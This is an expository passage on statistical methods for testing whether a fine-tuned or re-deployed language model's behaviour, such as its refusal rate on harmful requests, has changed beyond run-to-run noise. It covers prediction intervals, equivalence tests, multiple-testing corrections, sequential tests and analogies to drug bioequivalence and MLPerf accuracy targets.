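The main objection to neutral fine-tunes is that harmless data can make a model less safe. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on everyday instructions and found that both then gave more harmful responses. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues confirmed the effect on two other models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They removed the safety-related questions from two general-purpose datasets and trained each model on each dataset with five seeds, and compliance with harmful requests rose substantially every time.

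The size of the rise depended on the seed. In the widest case, five versions of a small Llama model, all trained on the same data with the same settings, complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. Random sampling of the answers contributed to that range. A company that trained only one neutral fine-tune could therefore misjudge its candidate by several points in either direction.

Fraser and colleagues also tested a milder control, in which they trained the Llama model on the same questions but with its own answers in place of the human-written ones. Compliance rose far less, and with one dataset it fell after the first pass through the data. New content therefore seems to cause most of the increase, with little coming from the mechanics of fine-tuning. The medicines company could use both kinds of control. Training on the model's own answers would show the effect of updating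 the weights with almost nothing new to learn, and training on plumbing manuals would add the effect of unfamiliar text.

Later results are more mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. Harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and less common later. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, a one-billion-parameter Llama was less safe, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen, which started out fairly unsafe, was safer. In the earlier study, compliance rose or stayed high over all five passes. A one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 became less safe in both studies. The results differ for the larger models, but the studies tested different larger models and mostly used different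 graders, and either could explain the disagreement.

A neutral fine-tune therefore has to meet the same conditions as any other reference, and evidence that it is harmless for one model doesn't show that it is harmless for another. If the neutral fine-tune weakens refusals, the evaluator also needs the comparison with the original model.

Some apparent harm may be grader error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and the AI grader marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. If the medicines company trained its control on multiple-choice questions and its candidate on textbook prose, the control could look dangerous and the candidate safe by comparison. The control data should have the same format as the textbooks, and someone should read a sample of the replies the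 grader marks as harmful.

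## Testing whether a change exceeds the reference variation

Suppose the medicines company also wants its model to refuse harmful requests, such as questions about how to poison someone, and has 500 prompts to test this. It runs the baseline on all 500 eight times, restarting the server each time, and the model refuses 91.2, 92.0, 90.6, 91.4, 92.4, 91.0, 91.8 and 90.8% of them. The fine-tune then refuses 89.6%. That is lower than any of the eight, but a ninth run of the baseline might have been lower too. To find out whether the fine-tune really changed, the company should work in this order:

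1. Choose the prompts, the measure, the reference variation and the false-alarm rate before seeing the candidate's results.
2. Run the baseline several times, repeating everything that the reference variation includes.
3. Calculate the range in which one more reference run would probably fall.
4. Run the candidate and check whether its result lies in that range.
5. Compare individual answers, in case gains and losses cancel.
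6. Allow for the number of behaviours tested, then give a verdict.

### The range for one more run

The eight runs have a mean of 91.4% and a standard deviation of 0.62 points. A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain a new run with a stated probability:

prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of reference runs and s is their standard deviation. t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in estimating s from a few runs. For eight runs and a probability of 95%, t is 2.36 and the interval runs from 89.8% to 93.0%. The fine-tune's 89.6% falls just outside it. If nothing had changed, a result this far from the mean in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

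Evaluators sometimes mistakenly use a confidence interval instead of a prediction interval to judge new runs. Luko and Brown, writing for the standards body ASTM, explain that a confidence interval is for an unknown quantity such as a mean, while a prediction interval is for future observations. The 95% confidence interval for the baseline's mean runs from 90.9% to 91.9%, and four of the eight reference runs fall outside it, so an evaluator who used it to judge new runs would often raise false alarms.

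The number of reference runs has a large effect on the width of the interval:

| Reference runs | Multiplier of s | Interval if s is 0.62 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | ±9.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | ±3.1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | ±1.9 |
| 8 | 2.5 | ±1.6 |
| 20 | 2.1 | ±1.3 |

Neuropsychologists use the same calculation to compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* that researchers often used to divide the patient's distance from the group's mean by the standard deviation and look up the result in a normal distribution. This older method produces too many false alarms when the group is small. It would give the fine-tune a p-value of 0.004 instead of 0.03.

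An evaluator who has only two runs of the baseline can also use repeated runs of other versions to estimate the noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) had five runs of one model configuration and two runs of each of 15 others. The five runs provide four degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the noise) and each pair provides one, which makes 19 in total. If the medicines company had two runs of the baseline and two of each of nine earlier versions, it would have ten degrees of freedom, and its multiplier would fall from 15.6 to 2.7. This works only if all the versions are about equally noisy, which wasn't true of the quantised builds that Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted.

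### What the interval assumes

The calculation assumes that, if nothing changed, the candidate's run and the reference runs are independent draws from the same distribution. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* warns that caching or gradual drift in a hosted service would break independence. Caching can make repeated runs agree more closely than independent runs would, and drift can make a candidate tested on Friday look different from a baseline tested on Monday.

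The interval also assumes that results are roughly normally distributed. NIST's software guide *PREDICTION LIMITS* cautions that the interval is less robust to non-normal data when it covers a single new observation. A statistics handout from Worcester Polytechnic Institute adds that a larger reference sample doesn't solve this, because the new observation still comes from the same non-normal distribution. A refusal rate over 500 prompts is usually close to normal if each prompt's outcome varies independently. It won't be if the rate is near 100%, where it has little room to rise, or if an occasional outage disrupts part of a run.

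Even when these assumptions hold, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of reference runs the company could have collected. If its eight runs are unusually similar, the interval will be too narrow for every candidate the company judges with them. A company that reuses the same runs for months could instead use a *tolerance interval*, which contains a chosen share of future runs with a chosen confidence. With eight runs, an interval that contains 95% of future runs with 95% confidence needs a multiplier of 3.7. This widens the range to 89.1% to 93.7%, which includes the fine-tune.

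### A test based on rank

An evaluator who doesn't trust the normal distribution can rank the runs. If nothing changed, the candidate is equally likely to take any place among the n + 1 runs, so the p-value for a fall is

p = (1 + number of reference runs at or below the candidate) / (n + 1)

The fine-tune is below all eight reference runs, which gives a p-value of 1/9, or 0.11. With n reference runs, this test's smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the company would need 19 runs to reach 0.05, or 39 if it wanted to detect rises as well as falls. The prediction interval gave a much smaller p-value from the same data because it assumed a particular distribution, and eight runs are too few to check that assumption.

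Running the candidate more than once strengthens the rank test with fewer runs overall. Suppose the company has five reference runs and two candidate runs, and both candidate runs score lower than all five reference runs. There are 21 ways to choose two runs out of seven, so this would happen by chance once in 21 times, a p-value of 0.048. That takes seven runs instead of 20, but if either candidate run scores above even one reference run, the p-value rises above 0.05.

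### Counting excess flips

A model's refusal rate can stay the same while the set of prompts it refuses changes. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore compare two flip rates on the same items:

paired excess = (candidate flips − reference flips) / number of items

Suppose 20 of the 500 prompts switched between refusal and compliance across the baseline's two runs, and 32 switched between the baseline's first run and the fine-tune. The paired excess is (32 − 20)/500, or 2.4 percentage points.

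A *bootstrap* shows how much the excess depends on the choice of prompts. A computer draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the excess. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval. Each prompt keeps both of its comparisons, so a prompt that flipped in both adds nothing to the excess. If 11 prompts flipped in both, the company's interval would run from about 0.3 to 4.5 points. The whole interval would be above zero, though only just, so the fine-tune would have changed more answers than this restart did.

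A difference that looks large in a table can fail this test. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's smaller model, switching kernels changed 10 decisions and restarting the FP8 build changed 5, but the interval for the excess ran from −0.08 to +0.54 percentage points, which includes zero. The bootstrap can't give a useful interval when no decisions flip, because every resample then gives zero. Blagojevich and Sunderland use an exact formula in those cases, and by that formula zero flips in 2,400 decisions is compatible with a true flip rate of up to 0.15%.

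Resampling prompts doesn't show how much the reference itself varies. For one of Blagojevich and Sunderland's 4-bit builds, the excess could be 132 or 114 decisions, depending on which two restarts they compared. The medicines company should average the number of flips across all 28 pairs of its eight runs. It should also rerun the fine-tune, because a candidate that is merely less consistent than the baseline will produce excess flips too.

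### Thousands of answers, eight repeats

The company's eight runs produced 4,000 answers, but for judging a newly started server they count as only eight repeats. The answers are *nested*: prompts sit within runs, and runs within server restarts. A disturbance that arises at a restart can affect every run on that server. With R restarts and K runs after each one, the error of the average refusal rate on these prompts is

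error = √( restart variance / R + run variance / (R × K) )

Suppose restarts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and repeated runs on one server have a standard deviation of 0.37, which together give the 0.62 that the company observed. If the company had done all eight runs without restarting the server, it would have measured a standard deviation of only about 0.37. But the fine-tune has different weights and needs a newly started server, so a prediction interval based on those runs would be too narrow. The company would flag an unchanged model nearly 30% of the time instead of 5%, and extra runs on the same server would raise that rate further.

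Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, such as a single answer, from the unit of analysis, which is what the conclusion is about. For a conclusion about harmful requests in general, the unit is the prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a standard formula for how far repeated answers overstate the evidence:

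design effect = 1 + ρ × (answers per prompt − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. It would be about 0.75 in the company's data, which gives a design effect of about 6.3. The 4,000 answers therefore carry as much information as roughly 640 independent ones. The overstatement can be much larger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that treating every generated answer as independent in one of its tests would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

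A significance test based only on questions can flag harmless variation. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On the question-answering benchmark nq, more pairs differed significantly than expected from the false-alarm rate, while on HellaSwag fewer did. The differences on nq may be real, but an evaluator who accepts retraining variation would still want a test that doesn't flag them.

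Estimating the variation at each level requires enough repeats at that level. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial using simulated ratings, estimated the variance between three models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An estimate from three restarts would be about as uncertain. Formulas that adjust for grouped data don't solve this. According to *GYROval*, they produce false alarms 8–12% of the time with 11 to 20 groups. The simplest solution is to restart the server before every run. If the company has already done several runs per restart, it can average the runs within each restart and treat each average as one reference run.

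### Testing whether free text has changed

Counting refusals reduces each answer to one of two categories. The method of Rauba and colleagues works on free text and tests whether the answers to a prompt change after an intervention, which can be a new prompt or a new model:

1. Draw the same number of answers from the baseline and the candidate.
2. Turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Calculate how similar the baseline's answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the candidate's.
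3. Measure the distance between these two sets of similarities. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence.
4. Shuffle the labels "baseline" and "candidate" among the answers many times, recalculating the distance each time.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

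The p-value is the number of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one, plus one, divided by the total number of shuffles plus one. The added ones count the real arrangement as one of the possibilities. If none of 99 shuffles gives a distance as large as the real one, the p-value is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) found that many programs leave out the added ones and can report a p-value of exactly zero.

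In one case study, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. GPT-4's answers changed significantly when it played a comedian or a conference reviewer, but not when it played a child, a robot from the future or any of four medical roles. In another, they compared eight other models with GPT-4, and only two gave significantly different answers. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, was not one of them. Its answers to medical questions do differ from GPT-4's, so the test probably had too few answers to detect the difference.

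The result also depends on the embedding model and the distance measure, and these choices are hard to justify in advance. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with the embedding model used for most of the experiments, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. Three of six distance measures flagged all four roles, and the other three flagged none. Telling a model to act as a doctor may well change its wording slightly, so the extra detections could be correct. An evaluator should choose the embedding model and distance measure before testing the candidate, and check on A/A comparisons that they give the expected number of false alarms.

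Shuffling single answers is valid only if answers from an unchanged model are interchangeable. Answers collected after different server restarts may not be, and the test would then detect restarts as changes. An evaluator who considers restart variation harmless should shuffle whole runs. With four runs of each version there are 70 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

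### Testing many behaviours at once

If the company tests 20 independent behaviours at a false-alarm rate of 5% each, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Rauba and colleagues suggest the *Bonferroni correction* as a default, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025. The two models they found to differ from GPT-4 both had a p-value of 0.02, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.006 for eight tests.

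Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which makes it strict. An evaluator who is screening many behaviours can control the *false discovery rate* instead, the expected share of declared changes that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

p at rank r ≤ q × r / number of tests

where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. It then declares a change for that test and every test ranked above it. Suppose the company's four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the other sixteen are above 0.05. With q at 0.05, the first four thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure declares three changes where Bonferroni would declare one. The fourth p-value, 0.03, belongs to the refusal rate, which the company can no longer declare changed. It could have avoided this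 by naming refusals in advance as the behaviour that decides the release and testing them separately.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the procedure to all 166 of its tests together, and 77 passed. On average, at most 5% of passing results should be false, or about four of the 77, but the procedure can't identify which. The study kept the tests together because splitting them by experiment would have controlled the error rate only within each experiment.

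If several candidates are compared with the same reference runs, and those runs happen to score high, every candidate will look low. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate for rank-based p-values that share a reference set, on average over possible reference sets. But small p-values require many reference runs. If only one of 20 candidates has changed, the rank test needs at least 399 reference runs to reach the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.0025.

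Evaluators can also search for changes they didn't think to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, had one language model read pairs of answers and describe how two versions differed. A second model then used each description to guess which version had written answers to new prompts. The prompts had to be new because a description tends to fit the answers it was based on, even if the difference between them arose by chance. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results to limit the expected share of false positives among the reported differences.

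For a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, an average of 108 of 135 descriptions passed on a set of prompts about personality and values. For a model with ten edited facts, 41 passed, although a standard yes/no test had shown almost no shift. One side effect was that the model tended to mention Albania and Belarus, apparently because some of the edits concerned that region. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 passed, but 10 of 50 did on a set of prompts about people and other named subjects.

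Pope and colleagues take the zero as evidence that their method doesn't invent differences. An A/A comparison would be a better check, because nobody knows whether the Harry Potter model behaves the same on those prompts. Some of the differences that passed were slight. Using the weakest descriptions to tell which of two answers came from which version would work only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

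### Planning the number of runs

The prediction interval also works for the average of several candidate runs. NIST gives the general form, where m is the number of candidate runs:

interval = mean ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

With s at 0.62 points, the company's options include:

| Reference runs | Candidate runs | Interval, in points | Smallest change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | ±1.6 | 2.2 |
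| 20 | 1 | ±1.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 | ±1.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4 | ±0.9 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 8 | ±0.7 | 1.0 |

Three extra candidate runs help far more than 92 extra reference runs. Rittmo and McIntosh explain that, with a single case, more controls improve the estimate of the normal range but don't reduce the chance variation in the case's own score. An evaluator can run the candidate again, whereas neuropsychologists often can't find a second patient with the same injury. If the candidate may be noisier than the baseline, the evaluator should estimate the candidate's standard deviation separately.

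The plan depends on s, which is imprecise when estimated from only a few runs. With eight runs, the 95% interval for the company's true standard deviation is about 0.4 to 1.3 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs for this purpose. Testing more behaviours also requires more data. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 behaviours, detecting the same change with the same power takes about 1.9 times as much.

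A plan can also count the wrong unit. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that its original calculation required 72 pairs of results per model and treated them as independent. The pairs were two attempts at each of 36 tasks, so the study's power depended on the 36 tasks, which no calculation had covered.

### Three verdicts

A test that allows only "changed" and "not changed" forces the evaluator to guess when the data are too weak to support either. *AgentAssay* (2026), a tool for testing AI agents, adds a third verdict. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is above a required level and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a required level of 85%, the result for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is inconclusive after 50 and 100 trials. The agent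 passes after 200, when the bottom of the interval reaches 85.3%.

A comparison with reference variation can use the same approach:

- *Changed*: the candidate falls outside the range expected from the reference, after any correction for multiple tests.
- *Within reference variation*: the candidate falls inside the range, and the data are precise enough to rule out a change that would matter. This requires a tolerance and an equivalence test.
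- *Unresolved*: neither of these holds.

The fine-tune's single run of 89.6% was only just outside the range, so the company restarts the server three more times and gets 90.4, 89.8 and 90.6%, an average of 90.3%. It judges these three runs alone, because the low first result was the reason for collecting them. A company that wants to keep adding runs until the answer is clear needs a sequential test. The table compares this result with two others that the company might have obtained, assuming that it had decided in advance to ignore changes of up to one point:

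| Candidate's result | Difference from baseline, with 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs averaging 90.3% | −1.1 (−2.1 to −0.1) | Changed |
| Eight runs averaging 91.2% | −0.2 (−0.9 to +0.5) | Within reference variation |
| One run at 91.0% | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.2) | Unresolved |

The fine-tune has changed, but the estimated fall is now 1.1 points instead of 1.8. First results that cross the alarm threshold tend to overstate the change, because chance helped push them over it.

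Evaluators often report "no change" when their results can't settle whether there was one. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how AI systems store memories, avoids this mistake. It measured a difference of 0.009 with a test that could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. It concludes that the data fit a small real effect at least as well as no effect, and that telling the two apart would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

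## Deciding how much change is acceptable and showing equivalence

A test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. If such a result counted as proof of equivalence, the medicines company could get almost any candidate approved by making the test small enough.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator assumes that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and approves the candidate only if the data contradict this assumption. A small or noisy test therefore makes approval harder.

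### Two one-sided tests

The usual method is called *two one-sided tests*. If δ is the tolerance, the evaluator tries to reject two hypotheses, that the candidate is worse by δ or more and that it is better by δ or more:

lower statistic = (observed difference + δ) / standard error

upper statistic = (δ − observed difference) / standard error

With plenty of data, each hypothesis is rejected at the 5% level if its statistic is above 1.645. Both are rejected exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ.

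Suppose the fine-tune scores 0.6 points below the baseline on a larger test, with a standard error of 0.5. The 90% interval is −0.6 ± (1.645 × 0.5), or −1.42 to +0.22. The verdict depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Lower statistic | Upper statistic | Larger p-value | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.036 | Yes |
| 1.0 point | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.21 | Not shown |

An ordinary test for a difference gives a p-value of 0.23 on the same data, so with a tolerance of 1.0 points the company has shown neither a change nor equivalence. The company has to write the tolerance down before the test because, after seeing this result, it would be tempting to decide that 1.5 points had been reasonable all along.

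The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the true difference can't be both too low and too high, so only one of the two tests can wrongly pass. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence therefore stays at or below 5%.

A difference can also be real but still acceptable. If the company collected enough data to cut the standard error to 0.2 and the gap stayed at −0.6, the interval would run from −0.93 to −0.27. The fine-tune would be worse than the baseline, but by less than a point.

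Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. With a standard error of 0.5 and a tolerance δ of 1.0, even an unchanged model would pass only about 28% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a standard error of about δ/2.9, which takes slightly more than twice as much data. If the fine-tune is truly 0.6 points worse, the company needs nearly ten times the original amount, because the true difference is close to the limit. The standard error also has to include the variation between restarts, as the prediction interval does, or the company will declare equivalence too easily.

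### When only one direction matters

Refusing more requests for help poisoning someone is no reason to reject a fine-tune. For a measure like this, where only a decrease matters, the evaluator needs only the lower of the two tests, called a *non-inferiority test*. The candidate passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −δ.

The company's refusal test shows how this differs from looking for a change. Across three runs, the fine-tune's refusal rate on harmful requests was 1.1 points lower than the baseline's, and the lower end of the 90% interval for the difference was −1.9 points. With a tolerance of two points, the fine-tune would pass even though its refusal rate has clearly changed. The company had set the tolerance at one point in advance, so the fine-tune fails.

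A company that wants stronger evidence can replace 1.645 with 1.96, which limits the risk of approving a candidate that is worse by δ to at most 2.5%. In the earlier example, this lowers the bottom of the interval from −1.42 to −1.58, so the fine-tune no longer passes with a margin of 1.5 points.

A model that refuses everything would pass the one-sided test. The company should therefore run a second non-inferiority test on harmless questions, such as how much paracetamol an adult can take, where more refusals would make the product worse.

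### Betting that the model has changed

These tests assume that the evaluator decides in advance how much data to collect. An evaluator who runs an ordinary test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will raise a false alarm nearly 20% of the time. Richter and colleagues designed a test that the evaluator can check after every prompt without this problem.

Their method needs a rule that gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, such as how toxic it is. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of the candidate's scores lies within a distance ε of the baseline's:

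H₀: D(baseline, candidate) ≤ ε

The test works like a series of bets against this hypothesis. A gambler starts with £1. For each prompt, both models answer, and the gambler's wealth W is multiplied by a betting score S:

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here b and b′ are the scores of the baseline's and the candidate's answers, and φ is a small neural network trained to distinguish the two models' scores. Its outputs stay between −½ and ½, so the gambler's wealth can't fall below zero. Suppose ε is 0.0038 and the network gives 0.10 for the baseline's score and −0.05 for the candidate's. S is then 1.15/1.0038, and £1 becomes about £1.15. If the two outputs were swapped, £1 would become about 85p. After each round, the network trains on all the scores so far. It trains on a score only after the gambler has bet on it, because a gambler who knew the outcome would always win.

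The distance D is the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any network of this kind could produce. If the null hypothesis is true, that gap is at most ε, so the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε). The gambler therefore can't expect to gain from any bet. If the candidate is further away than ε, a network that learns to separate the two models will make money on average. The gambler's wealth would pass £20 after about 300 prompts if each prompt multiplied it by 1.01.

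The evaluator stops and declares a change when wealth reaches 1/α, which is £20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Under Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with £1 and has no favourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. This limit holds however long the game lasts, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero, so that any change counted. They removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When comparing a model with itself using different sampling seeds, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

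To allow for some change, they needed a value for ε, and they took it from the distance between Llama 3 and a familiar variant:

| Variant that set the tolerance | ε | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with different sampling settings | 0.0038 | Toxicity | Flagged all five instruction-tuned models in all 24 repeats |
| Llama 3 with worked examples in the prompt | 0.0072 | Translation | Flagged a specialist multilingual model in nearly all of 32 repeats |
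| Llama 3 tuned to refuse less | 0.076 | Toxicity | Flagged almost none of the five |

Between the two toxicity settings, the detection rate for each of the five models fell as ε approached that model's distance from Llama 3.

The largest tolerance, 0.076, shows the danger of taking ε from a bad model. One of the five models, tuned on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than the version tuned to refuse less, and further from the original. The test hardly ever flagged it at this tolerance, probably because its distance was only slightly over the limit. The smallest tolerance isn't obviously harmless either. It came from a change in sampling settings that raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 and the maximum length from 100 to 250 tokens, and a careful company might retest after such a change.

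ε is also hard to interpret. A refusal rate that falls by one point has a plain meaning, but a neural-network distance of 0.0072 doesn't. Nor is it a fixed property of two models. Richter and colleagues found that for two of their fine-tuned checkpoints the estimated distance kept growing as the network trained on more data, until they ran out of prompts. Their values of ε therefore come from a compromise between estimates with little and much training data, and an evaluator who used another network or another number of prompts would have to estimate ε again.

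The distance doesn't show whether a change is for the better or worse. The multilingual model that the translation test flagged was much better than Llama 3, averaging 0.297 against 0.168 on a measure of overlap with reference translations. The evaluator should therefore look at the answers after an alarm.

The absence of an alarm from this test doesn't show equivalence. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate is within the tolerance, whereas the null hypothesis for two one-sided tests is that it is outside. A candidate just beyond ε might not trigger an alarm for thousands of prompts. The method suits a regulator or customer who wants early warning of a change, but a company that wants to certify a release still needs an equivalence test.

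### Should the tolerance come from noise or from harm?

Setting ε from sampling variation makes the noise floor the tolerance. This is convenient because the evaluator has already measured the noise floor, and it avoids rejecting a candidate for differences that users already live with. But it bases the tolerance on something unrelated to safety. If the medicines company moved to a noisier engine and the standard deviation of its scores doubled, its tolerance would double too, even though patients would be no safer. On a deterministic server the noise floor is zero, so every fine-tune would fail.

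The alternative is to work back from the harm that a change would do:

tolerance = acceptable extra harm per year / (questions per year × harm per wrong answer)

Suppose the company answers 20,000 questions a year about children's doses, and its pharmacists estimate that one wrong answer in 50 leads a parent to give a wrong dose. If the company will accept at most one extra wrong dose a year, the tolerance for a rise in the rate of wrong answers is 1/(20,000 × 0.02), or 0.25 percentage points.

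The noise floor determines how much testing this takes. If both versions vary by 0.7 points from run to run, the company needs about 100 runs of each for an 80% chance of approving a fine-tune that is no worse. It also needs enough different questions about doses. A company that can't do this much testing should report the result as unresolved, or have a pharmacist check dose answers before parents see them. Widening the tolerance to whatever the test can detect would hide the fact that the test was too small.

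Estimates of harm are often guesses, and for some behaviours, such as a slightly more formal tone, there may be no sensible way to make one. For those behaviours, the noise floor is a reasonable default limit on change, because a mistake would do little harm. For anything that can hurt someone, a rough estimate of harm is a better basis for the limit than a precise measurement of noise, and the company can at least discuss the estimate with its pharmacists.

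### How drug regulators allow for variation

Drug regulators faced the same choice and combined the two approaches. Before approving a generic drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants evidence that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. *Evaluation of a scaling approach for the bioequivalence of highly variable drugs* (2008) describes the ordinary rule, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages to lie between 80% and 125%. On a logarithmic scale, this is a pair of one-sided tests with a tolerance of ln(1.25), or 0.223.

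Some drugs produce very different blood levels in the same person from one dose to the next. With enough of this variation, even a second batch of the original could fail a study of normal size. Schuirmann (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, sets out the FDA's rule for these drugs:

(μT − μR)² / σ² < (ln 1.25 / 0.25)²

μT and μR are the average logarithms of the blood measurement for the generic and the original, and σ is the standard deviation of the original *against itself*, within the same person. Taking square roots, the tolerance is 0.89 × σ, so it grows in proportion to the original's own variation. The FDA uses this rule only when the estimate of σ is at least 0.294, which corresponds to variation of about 30%. Below that, the ordinary limits apply.

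Certara, a company that sells software for drug studies, tabulates the resulting limits beside those of the European Medicines Agency (EMA):

| Variation of the original within a person | FDA limits | EMA limits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 80–125% | 80–125% |
| 30% | 77–130% | 80–125% |
| 40% | 71–141% | 75–134% |
| 50% | 66–152% | 70–143% |
| 60% | 61–164% | 70–143% |

The EMA stops widening its limits once the original drug's variability reaches 50%. The FDA has no such cap, but it also requires the measured ratio to lie between 80% and 125%, so a generic can't pass with a large measured difference just because variability is high. If the original varies by 60%, the scaled limits extend to 164%, but a generic that measures 130% of the original still fails.

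The justification is that the original drug went through clinical trials with all its variation, and the FDA presumes it safe and effective. If patients' blood levels swing widely and the drug still works safely, then a wide range of levels must be safe, and a somewhat larger difference between products should be safe too.

This argument applies only to the original's variation. Results can also vary because the generic is erratic or because some people respond differently to the two products, and neither is a sign of safety. Volunteers therefore take the original at least twice, so that the FDA can make an A/A comparison of the original alone.

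For drugs with a narrow safe range, such as the blood thinner warfarin, the FDA uses scaling to tighten the limits. If the original's σ is 0.10, the limits are 90% to 111%. The generic must also pass the ordinary 80–125% test, however variable the original is. The study must also show that the generic's standard deviation is less than 2.5 times the original's.

An evaluator could adapt the rule for highly variable drugs to language models:

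scaled tolerance = δ × s / s₀, when s is greater than s₀

Here δ is the tolerance based on harm, s is the baseline's standard deviation between runs, and s₀ is the standard deviation at which the tolerance starts to widen. The observed difference must also be no larger than δ. If the medicines company set δ at 1 point and s₀ at 0.5, its baseline's standard deviation of 0.62 would give a scaled tolerance of 1.24 points. The fine-tune's fall of 1.1 points would still fail, because it is larger than δ.

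The analogy fails in two ways. First, few baseline models have been through anything like a clinical trial, so there is usually less evidence that the baseline and its variation are safe. Second, patients experience the swings in their blood levels, whereas much of the variation in a model's score comes from the test. A 30-question exam or an inconsistent grader makes scores vary without showing what users can tolerate. Only variation that reaches users and has been checked for harm should widen a tolerance. For answers about children's doses, the warfarin rule is the better guide.

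### MLPerf's accuracy targets

The most widely used numerical tolerances for changed models come from a speed contest. MLPerf is a set of benchmarks, run by the industry group MLCommons, in which companies show how fast their hardware runs a given model. Entrants may quantise the model, so MLCommons sets a minimum accuracy to stop them from gaining speed by ruining it. Its targets for four language models, the first three from MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* and the last from an announcement by MLCommons (2026), are:

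| Model | Minimum accuracy | Limit on answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 99% or 99.9% of the 32-bit score | More than 90% of the reference |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99% of the 16-bit score | 90–110% of the reference |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% of the reference score of 81.91% | None listed |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 82.92% on AIME 2024, 74.95% on GPQA Diamond, 84.68% on LiveCodeBench | Within 10% of the reference |

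Three of these models were still in the September 2026 round of results, according to HardverFokusz's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). The length limits matter because a system that writes shorter answers finishes sooner.

For DeepSeek-R1, 99% of the reference means a tolerance of 0.82 points. The results table lists the reference as a 16-bit model, but the MLCommons announcement of the benchmark describes it as 8-bit. If it was 8-bit, the tolerance doesn't count any accuracy the model had already lost.

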